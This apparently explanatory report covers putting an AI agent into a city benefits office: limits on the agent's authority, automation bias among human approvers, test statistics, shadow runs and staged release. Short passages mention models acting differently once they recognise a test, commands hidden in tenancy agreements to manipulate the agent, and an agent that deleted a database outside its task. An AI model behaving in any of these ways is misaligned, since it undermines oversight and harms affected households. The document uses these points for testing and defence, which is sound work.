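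The World Economic Forum similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority, meaning the permissions an organisation grants it. Authority can include the power to make binding commitments on the organisation's behalf, which a list of the agent's tools might not show. The Forum's main addition is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document that authorises one agent for one defined workflow. It records the agent's scope, permissions and controls, the evidence behind them, the people accountable, and how often they must renew the authorisation. IMDA offers more help in choosing limits, while the profile makes it easier to check later whether anyone has widened them. The Forum also advises starting with work where errors have minor consequences and staff can reverse them, which rules out stopping a family's housing support.

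### Whether a human approver makes a system safe

Organisations often respond to worries about an agent by promising that a person will approve its decisions. This safeguard depends on the person recognising wrong recommendations, and several recent experiments have tested whether people do.

Gosciak and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles the benefits office. Between May and July 2025, they asked 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles to answer 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food assistance, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

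On 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. On easy questions, which most of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect), and their years of experience made little difference.

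These caseworkers advise clients on many programmes, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Officials who decide one kind of claim and can consult the rulebook should do better. The caseworkers also often rejected good advice, so they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct.

Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after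 statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the gap on those three was probably wider. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A system's good track record can make people more likely to miss its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A caseworker who approves the benefits agent's stops would see about 29 sound ones for each wrong one, a much better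 record than the radiologists saw.

Other studies find a weaker effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing tasks suited to their field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

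The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. For safety, the more important figure is how often people accept the advice when it is wrong. If caseworkers approved all 20 of the agent's wrong stops, those would still be only 3.3% of the 600 they reviewed. The reviewers could therefore appear to make very few mistakes in a monthly report even though they had caught nothing.

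In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors swapped a correct answer for a wrong one in 23 of all 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and the AI wrong, doctors abandoned their correct answer 17 times, or about 35%.

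When doctors thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought a source did support it. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so this doesn't prove that the sources caused the change. It is still a reason to worry about the old-rule fault. An agent that applies last month's income limit could quote it accurately from a genuine city document, and a caseworker who checked the quotation would find that it matched.

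Approval therefore reduces ordinary errors without eliminating them. If caseworkers miss a share m of the agent's 20 wrong stops a month, 20m get through, or 10 if they miss half. Caseworkers can't add wrong stops of their own as long as they can only confirm or refuse the agent's proposals, so the total can't exceed 20. For the old-rule fault, m could be close to 1, because the document that misleads the agent may also mislead the caseworkers.

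### Making approval more reliable

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how long each review takes. Reviewers who rarely reject or change anything, or who respond very quickly, may be approving without checking. The office can also look for individual reviewers whose pattern differs sharply from their colleagues'.

The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because it also falls when the agent improves. If 20 of 600 stops are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 3.3% of them and one who misses half the errors overrides 1.7%. The office doesn't know the true number of wrong stops, so it can't tell from a rate of 1.7% whether it has a careless reviewer or a better agent. The medical trials suggest a more direct check. If the office added 20 invented cases containing known mistakes to each month's queue, and made sure none could reach the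 payment system, the share that reviewers caught would estimate 1 − m.

The design of the approval screen can also affect whether reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If an office asked for a reason only when a caseworker refused a stop, approving would take less effort than refusing, so the office should ask for a reason in both cases.

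Another option is to warn reviewers which recommendations look doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The benefits office could use similar warnings to catch misread payslips, but they would not help with an outdated rule if the other models used the same rulebook.

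Too many requests for approval can also tire the people who review them. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without approval but needs it to change them or run commands. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. If the benefits office requires approval only for decisions that could leave a household unable to pay its rent, its caseworkers will be able to give each one more attention.

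### What Moonshot gave up

A developer can also limit the model itself before anyone deploys it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

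Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to write an attack that would run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

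The cut therefore undid only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. It did lower the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim to keep open models from pushing the limits of hacking. But a limit that depends on competitors rises whenever one of them releases a more capable model, unlike an acceptance threshold that a deployer fixes in advance. And 81% is high for a model that nobody can recall. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

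The case shows that a company in a competitive market will sometimes give up capability on purpose and publish how much. The released model remained strong at ordinary coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Maier reports no coding score for the version that kept the security material, so it isn't clear how much useful ability the model lost through the cut.

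It also suggests that removing training data is an imprecise way to remove a skill, probably because general coding ability also supports hacking. A deployer can usually be more exact by blocking the action itself. However capable the benefits agent is, it can't change a bank account number if the payment system rejects the request and the agent can't reach a stray credential like the one at PocketOS.

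### Limits for the benefits agent

The office can now limit each action according to who would suffer from a mistake and how easily staff could correct it. The details are invented.

| Action | Limit | How the office enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents | Only the file of the household whose case is open | Access ends when the case closes |
| Continue or raise a payment | The agent may decide, up to a 20% rise | The payment system rejects larger rises |
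| Reduce or stop a payment | A caseworker decides | The agent's credential can't send either instruction |
| Send a letter | Standard letters only | The mailing program holds them until the next morning |
| Change bank details or demand repayment | Never | The agent has no access to either function |

The central rule is that no payment stops unless a person decides to stop it. The rule also has to cover reductions, because cutting a payment to almost nothing would do the same harm. If no caseworker is available, the payment continues. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached.

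To make this a real decision, the caseworker should see the household's documents and the current income limit, record a view, and only then see the agent's proposal. The limit should come directly from the policy team, so that an outdated rule in the agent's instructions doesn't mislead the caseworker as well as the agent. Recording a view first doesn't guarantee independence, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave way. If the caseworker and the agent disagree, the payment should continue until a second caseworker has looked at the case.

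The office should keep the daily cap of 50 stops even with these checks. If the old-rule fault sent 800 proposals to the caseworkers in one morning, they would need 133 hours to review them at ten minutes each, and a manager might press them to hurry. With the cap, the backlog would prompt an investigation instead.

If 900 cases a month ended in a reduction, in addition to the 600 stops, caseworkers would decide 1,500 cases. This would take 250 hours, or somewhat less than two full-time posts. The agent would still decide the other 8,500 alone. Its mistakes in those cases would mostly cost the city money, but they could also hurt households if the city later demanded repayment, so the office should also decide in advance not to recover overpayments that the agent caused.

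The office could relax some of these limits later if the evidence supported it. While they are in place, the office needs a new error estimate. The expected rate of 0.2% was for an agent that stopped payments by itself, and the new estimate should cover how often the agent and a caseworker together would wrongly stop one.

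## Testing before release and what a clean result proves

The benefits office can start replacing its expected error rate with a measured one by giving the agent old cases and checking its proposals. An error is a proposal to stop a payment that should continue. Because caseworkers can reject these proposals, the agent and caseworkers together can't have a higher error rate than the agent alone.

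### The rule of three

Suppose the agent handles n cases without an error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The office can therefore rule out any rate at which a clean result would have less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that it can't rule out is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves

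(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, as long as the report covers more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a risk above about 3%, but a risk of disaster just below that would still be high.

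The office needs 598 clean cases to show that the agent's error rate is below the staff's 0.5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. With 500 cases arriving each working day, the first test would take a little more than a day and the second would take six days.

The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of 0.5% or more would get through 598 cases without an error at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 0.5%, because that chance also depends on what the office knew about the agent beforehand.

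A clean result also proves much less about small groups. If one household in ten has irregular wages, the 598 cases will include about 60 such households, and the upper bound for them is about 5%, ten times the staff's overall rate. To show a rate below 0.5% for these households, the office would need 598 clean cases from them alone.

### Choosing a pass mark

A test can also reject a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has a 0.998⁵⁹⁸ chance, or about 30%, of getting through 598 cases without an error. So about 70% of the time, the office would reject an agent that makes fewer than half as many errors as its staff. A single error in 598 cases raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate to about 0.8%, so the office can no longer show that the agent is better than the staff, but this doesn't show that the agent is worse.

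A larger test can allow some errors and remain just as strict. In each row of this table, an agent only as good as the staff has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 30% |
| 1 | 947 | 44% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 75% |
| 10 | About 3,390 | 92% |

Requiring zero errors in a small test mostly makes the result depend on luck. If the office has enough cases, it does better to test 3,390 and allow ten errors. An agent has a good chance of passing a zero-error test only if its true error rate is well below the threshold. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.05% would pass the 2,995-case test for a 0.1% threshold only 22% of the time.

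The office should fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before it sees any results. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 5% chance of completing a test of 598 cases without an error. If the office ran five separate tests of that size and accepted any clean one, the agent's chance of passing would rise to 23%. If the developer uses the failed cases to correct the agent, the next test needs new cases, because the corrections may have fixed only the old ones.

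The upper bound is useful for deciding whether an agent passes, but it is a poor forecast. An office that budgeted for the 0.5% upper bound after 598 clean cases would plan for 50 wrongly stopped payments a month, even though the agent had made no mistakes in testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations like this one, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The paper recommends combining the test result with everything else known about the risk and using the whole range of plausible rates in those calculations.

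### Failures too rare to test for

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Based on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

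That calculation assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, and called for new test methods and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it could be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

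At the benefits office, ordinary errors, like injuries, are common enough to measure in a few thousand cases. The old-rule fault, in which an outdated income limit wrongly stops 800 payments, is rarer, like a road death, because it can happen only when the rules change. On the earlier figures, the agent beats the staff on average only if it misses fewer than about 1 in 13 rule changes. To show that with 95% confidence, the office would need 39 rule changes without a miss, which would take six and a half years at six changes a year. Testing another 10,000 cases between two changes would not shorten that time.

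### When the calculation does not apply

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule of three requires independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A test of an AI agent can easily violate these assumptions.

Suppose the 598 test cases consist of 26 payslips from each of 23 employers, and the agent either reads all of an employer's payslips correctly or misreads them all. The office has then tested 23 things, not 598, and the upper bound is about 12%. When cases in a group are only partly alike, a common correction is to divide n by

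1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) measures how closely their outcomes go together, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 598 payslips would be worth only about 171 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 1.8%.

*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, shows this kind of clustering. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts at a question (four tries at each of four variants) right only about 61% of the time. The five best models averaged 86%, because their failures clustered in particular questions. Clustering raises this average, but a household whose letter is one the agent can't read may get the same wrong answer every time.

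Rewording old cases is an easy way to enlarge a test, but the extra cases aren't fully independent. In the study, ρ for variants of the same question was between 0.09 and 0.20 among the 12 best models. If the office turned 150 cases into 600 by rewording each one three times, and its agent behaved similarly, the 600 would count as roughly 375 to 470 independent cases. The upper bound after a clean result would be about 0.6% to 0.8%, so the office couldn't show that the agent did better than its staff.

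The test cases also have to resemble the live ones. An archive of mostly typed payslips will give a low error rate even if the agent can't read handwriting, and adding more typed payslips won't correct that. Minor details of the set-up, such as spacing in the input, can also shift a model's performance considerably, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. The office should therefore test the agent with the instructions, tools and model version it plans to use, and test again when any of them changes.

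Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If the test households all live on "Example Street" and every document carries the same date, the agent has a clue that no payment is at stake. The measured error rate then describes how the agent acts in tests, and running more cases like these won't show how often it errs in live use. Realistic documents reduce this problem, though the office can't be sure it has removed every clue.

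### What old cases cannot reveal

A more basic limitation is that archived cases can't reveal the old-rule fault. Suppose the office tests the agent in June on cases from April and May. The agent's instructions contain the income limit that applied to those cases, so the agent gets them right. In July the council raises the limit, but nobody updates the instructions. The agent then stops payments that should continue, even though its reading and arithmetic haven't changed since the test.

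A larger archive wouldn't show whether the next rule will reach the agent. With 10,000 clean cases, the office could only put the rate of ordinary errors below 0.03%. Cases from before and after an earlier rule change would be more useful, but only if the agent had to find out about the change as it would in service. If the tester loads the right limit for each date, the test skips the step that fails, which is getting the new limit to the agent.

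The archive's answers are also sometimes wrong. Staff wrongly stop payment in 0.5% of cases, so about three of the 598 old cases will contain a wrong stop. An agent that made no mistakes would appear to fail those three, while one that copied the staff's mistakes would appear perfect. The office therefore needs experienced caseworkers to decide the test cases again, at least wherever the agent and the record disagree. They should also check some of the cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

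### Testing what an agent does

An agent can cause damage while producing a correct answer. For example, the benefits agent might write a household an accurate letter after changing another household's record by mistake. Many failures are visible only in an agent's trajectory, which is the record of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that testers should examine this record.

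The tester should also check the state of the systems afterwards. In a copy of the payment system, the office would compare every record before and after each case and count any change outside that household's file as a failure, even if the decision was right. PocketOS would have needed this kind of check to catch its agent, because the agent's assigned task had nothing to do with deleting a database.

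The correct result is often hard to specify because an agent can do a job properly in several ways. One solution, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, is to check whether results relate to each other as they should. The office may not know exactly what a complicated household should receive, but it knows that the order of the documents shouldn't matter. If support falls as income rises, it also knows that a higher wage alone must not increase the payment. The tester can change one detail in thousands of cases and look for results that break these rules, without working out the right answer to any case.

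Repeated runs reveal decisions that change by chance. On average across the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The other half came from questions that it got wrong every time, and repetition doesn't expose those errors unless somebody knows the correct answer. Repeating cases also doesn't replace testing new ones. Running 599 cases five times gives 2,995 runs, but it doesn't show an error rate below 0.1%. The office would do better to put most of its effort into different cases and repeat only those in which a payment might stop. If the agent's answer varies for a household, a caseworker should decide the case from the start.

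Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the agent responds. The tester might make the payment system time out after accepting an instruction, rename a field in the database, or return half a document. The hazard analysis provides a list of faults to try, such as the time-out that leads the agent to send the same stop twice.

Hostile inputs test whether an outsider can manipulate the agent. The office could hide commands in tenancy agreements, ask the agent for a neighbour's file, or try to persuade it to use a credential it shouldn't have. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and will keep using one that works. Even if 598 attacks fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be 0.5% or higher. A series of failed attacks mostly shows that these testers didn't find a weakness.

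These tests seem to be rare in practice. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those covered security. They also report that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs. Without one, the office can at least require a test for every row of its hazard analysis and record which rows it could not test.

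The test itself can also be faulty. El Filali and Bedar point out that an agent may fail because the task is ambiguous or the test set-up is broken, not because the agent is weak. A faulty set-up can also let a weak agent pass. If the copy of the payment system accepts every instruction, the agent never has to deal with a refusal. When a second AI model grades the results, it adds its own errors. In one group of questions that Kelly and colleagues describe, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a grader from a different company may still miss what the agent missed. People should read a sample of the trajectories themselves, including some that passed.

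The office can test for the old-rule fault by simulating a rule change. It would invent a new income limit, set a start date, and prepare cases just above and below both the old and new limits. Some households in the test should report their change before the start date and get a decision after it. The test should begin with the council's announcement and go through the policy team, because that is where the fault begins. If an engineer loads the new limit directly into the test system, the agent will probably pass and the office will have learned little about the real danger.

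Matching the earlier calculation would take 39 clean simulations, and even those would be weaker evidence than they appear, because the same few people would carry out each one, so the simulations would not be independent, and people tend to be more careful during a drill. Simulations are still better for finding the fault than for estimating how often it will happen, and they are worthwhile because a single failure would reveal a gap that the office can close before any household loses money.

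### The shadow run

The last test before release is a shadow run, in which the agent works on live cases while people still make every decision, so that the office can compare its work with theirs. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British evaluation of software that looks for signs of lung cancer. No clinicians could see the software's output during the evaluation, and the hospital used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

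The Epic Sepsis Model is a strong argument for testing a system on one's own cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released the model to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study from the University of Michigan, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

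The researchers also calculated how often a patient with sepsis would score higher than a patient without it. They got 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The developers had therefore built a model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, but clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by how often the agent agreed with the staff.

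The Michigan study used past records from one hospital system, after many other systems had already adopted the model. A shadow run could have given each of them a similar comparison before its doctors saw any alerts. One hospital's result would not have been enough for the others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model gave scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

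Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, where the new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the old one in all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia a threshold of 37. With each system's threshold set this way, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model had already been adjusted to each site's past patients, but Wong and colleagues still advise each institution to test it locally.

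An AI system that does well on archived cases can do much worse on live ones. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a system that reads doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 archived notes, it had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines the share of the system's findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran the system silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025. The score fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones, and the system's severity grades matched the human review in only 62% of notes.

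The live scores also cover judgements about severity and cause, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers combined the results. They attribute the drop mainly to changes in the notes, which came from later years, used different templates and described a wider range of patients. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, so a newer one might do better on both sets of notes. But the documents would still change after its developers had finished adjusting it.

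When research staff in the study graded side effects without AI, their agreement with one another was only 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If caseworkers disagree that much about difficult households, the office can't treat any one caseworker's decision as the correct answer in a shadow run.

### A shadow run in the benefits office

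Suppose the office runs the agent in shadow for two months, covering 20,000 cases and one rule change. The agent gets read-only access and writes its proposals to a separate file. The office removes every credential that would let it do more, because the agent must not be able to affect a real case during a shadow run, for example by stopping a payment. The caseworkers don't see the proposals, since these might influence the decisions the office wants to compare them with.

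An experienced reviewer then examines every case where only one side would have stopped the payment, without knowing which decision came from the agent. On the office's figures, the staff would wrongly stop about 100 payments and the agent would propose about 40 wrong stops, so wrong stops would account for at most about 140 of these disagreements. The rest would be payments that one side correctly stopped and the other didn't. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases where both sides agreed.

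If the agent made 40 errors, the 95% range for its error rate would be about 0.14% to 0.26%, well below the staff's 0.5%. This would be much better evidence than a clean result on 598 archived cases, because it would come from current documents and wouldn't depend on the agent making no mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also recommends using silent runs to check performance in subgroups and to estimate how many alerts a system will produce. The office would therefore calculate a separate error rate for households with irregular wages and count the stops that caseworkers would have to review each day.

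The same two months would give the office a precise measurement of the errors that affect 20 households a month, but very little evidence about the old-rule fault, which could affect 800. If the agent missed the rule change, the office would see a sudden rise in disagreements, and no household would lose money. This is a good reason to include a rule change in the shadow run. But if the agent applied the new limit correctly, the office would have only one success in one attempt. By the calculation behind the rule of three, that would rule out only a chance of failure above 95%.

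A shadow run also doesn't show how people will respond to the agent. Caseworkers never see its proposals during the run, so the comparison can't show whether they would come to trust them too much, or how many wrong stops they would approve. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly says that a silent trial in a hospital can't directly establish whether the software saves pathologists time. The office also wouldn't learn whether households understand the agent's letters, because it wouldn't send any.

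*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, found that silent trials vary widely in method, and cites another review that found no formal guidance for them. The office should therefore write down in advance how long its own silent trial will last, who will settle disagreements and how many errors it will accept. It would still need a small first release, with real payments, to learn how caseworkers and households respond.

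## Releasing in stages, with rules for stopping

In a staged release, the benefits office starts the agent on a small share of real cases and widens its use only when the results justify it. *Statement 35* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires the country's government agencies to use a phased roll-out.

The main advantage is that a mistake reaches fewer people before anyone notices it. The number of cases the agent decides before the first warning is roughly

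share of cases × cases per month × months until an error surfaces.

At a 10% stage, the agent handles 1,000 cases a month. If errors surface after two weeks, perhaps because households notice only when their rent payments bounce, the agent will have decided about 500 cases, compared with about 5,000 at full release. The old-rule fault would wrongly stop about 80 payments instead of 800. Finding errors in one week instead of two would halve the number of payments wrongly stopped, as would halving the agent's share of cases.

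### What to widen, and in what order

IMDA suggests expanding an agent's users, tools and access to systems in stages. For example, GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first it gave them only to its own staff, blocked connections to outside tools and kept the agents away from critical systems. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. It is now extending the agents to other government agencies, and will extend them to contractors later. During the first phase, GovTech also found that constant approval requests were tiring people, so it let the agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking.

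The benefits office can expand the release by involving more caseworkers, giving the agent a larger share of cases, permitting more actions or allowing it more autonomy. The office should make only one of these changes at a time. If it raised the share of cases and removed an approval step in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in errors. Here is an invented example of a staged release plan.

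| Cases a month | What the agent decides alone | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nothing | 1,000 cases, and caseworkers catch at least 15 of 20 planted errors |
| 1,000 | Continued payments and rises of up to 20% | 3,390 cases with no more than 10 wrong stops, including one rule change |
| 3,000 | The same | Another rule change without a fault, and a successful rollback drill |
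| 10,000 | The same | Nothing further planned |

No stage lets the agent stop a payment by itself. That would be a new release, and it would need its own evidence.

The office should pick the 1,000 cases at random. Starting with simple households would be less risky, but good results for people with one steady job wouldn't show how the agent handles irregular wages. Random selection also allows a fair comparison with the cases that staff decide in the same month.

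Limits have to be lower at stages where the agent handles fewer cases. The daily cap of 50 stops suits an agent that handles every case and normally proposes 30 stops a day. At the 10% stage it proposes about three, and a cap of 50 would let all 80 wrong stops from the old-rule fault through within two days. A cap of ten would rarely interfere with normal work and would reveal the fault on the first day.

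### Counting cases instead of weeks

If every stage lasts one month, a 1% stage yields 100 cases and a 50% stage yields 5,000. A clean record in 100 cases would be far too little evidence that the agent matched the staff, but the release would still move to the next stage when the month ended.

The plan above therefore requires 3,390 cases, which take about three and a half months to arrive. The office should count only cases old enough for an error to have surfaced. When errors take two weeks to surface, the latest 500 decisions may contain mistakes nobody has noticed, so the office should wait another two weeks after the last case before counting errors.

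The office still has to wait for rule changes to happen before it can gather evidence about them, so it should set a minimum number of cases, a waiting period and a list of events that the stage must include.

### Checking the results more than once

An impatient office might check the agent's record after 598, 947, 2,100 and 3,390 cases, and widen the release the first time the agent's errors were within the limit for that check (0, 1, 5 and 10 respectively). An agent no better than the staff would have about a 13% chance of passing at least one of these checks, compared with 5% for any single check.

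The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With four checks, each can allow only a 1.25% chance of a false pass, so the first would require 875 clean cases instead of 598. Medical trials often save most of the 5% for the final check. Passing early then requires very strong evidence, but the standard at the final check hardly changes.

To check for harm, the office should look at its results every day, and it doesn't need statistical proof before it pauses the agent. Pausing too late can leave families without money for rent, which is worse than the staff time lost to an unnecessary pause.

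The office needs to know how often chance alone would trigger a stop rule. At the 10% stage, an agent with an error rate of 0.2% proposes about two wrong stops a month. A rule that suspends the agent after six wrong stops in one month would produce a false alarm about once in five years. If the agent's error rate were twice the staff's, the rule would suspend it in the first month 93% of the time. If the two error rates were equal, the chance would be 38%. The rule can therefore guard against serious deterioration, but the office needs the larger count of 3,390 cases to judge smaller differences between the agent and the staff.

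### Utah's acne prescriptions

In autumn 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the process. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The system then prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, until it reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors review a sample of cases, plus every side effect and every case the system refers to a person.

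ABC News and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a monthly check of 10% of prescriptions, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly one. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

The system can choose only from approved skin treatments and can't prescribe pills. Fixed rules that the model can't override, called "hard stops", exclude minors, patients with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. It makes sense to apply these rules before treatment, because a review a week later couldn't undo a pregnant patient's exposure to an unsuitable drug.

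Nolla can move to the next stage only when it has at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state's policy office also requires that the system has missed no hard stop. The two early stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively, which gives side effects some time to appear.

The numbers of patients are small, however. If none of the first 100 patients suffered serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would still be about 3%. For 500 patients, it would be about 0.6%. Even these figures make the system look slightly safer than the evidence supports. Two doctors approved everything the first 100 patients received, so their results reflect the system and the doctors together. If the 500 patients include those 100, only 400 tested the system prescribing directly, and the bound for them is about 0.75%. That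 bound may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be far too high for a heart drug.

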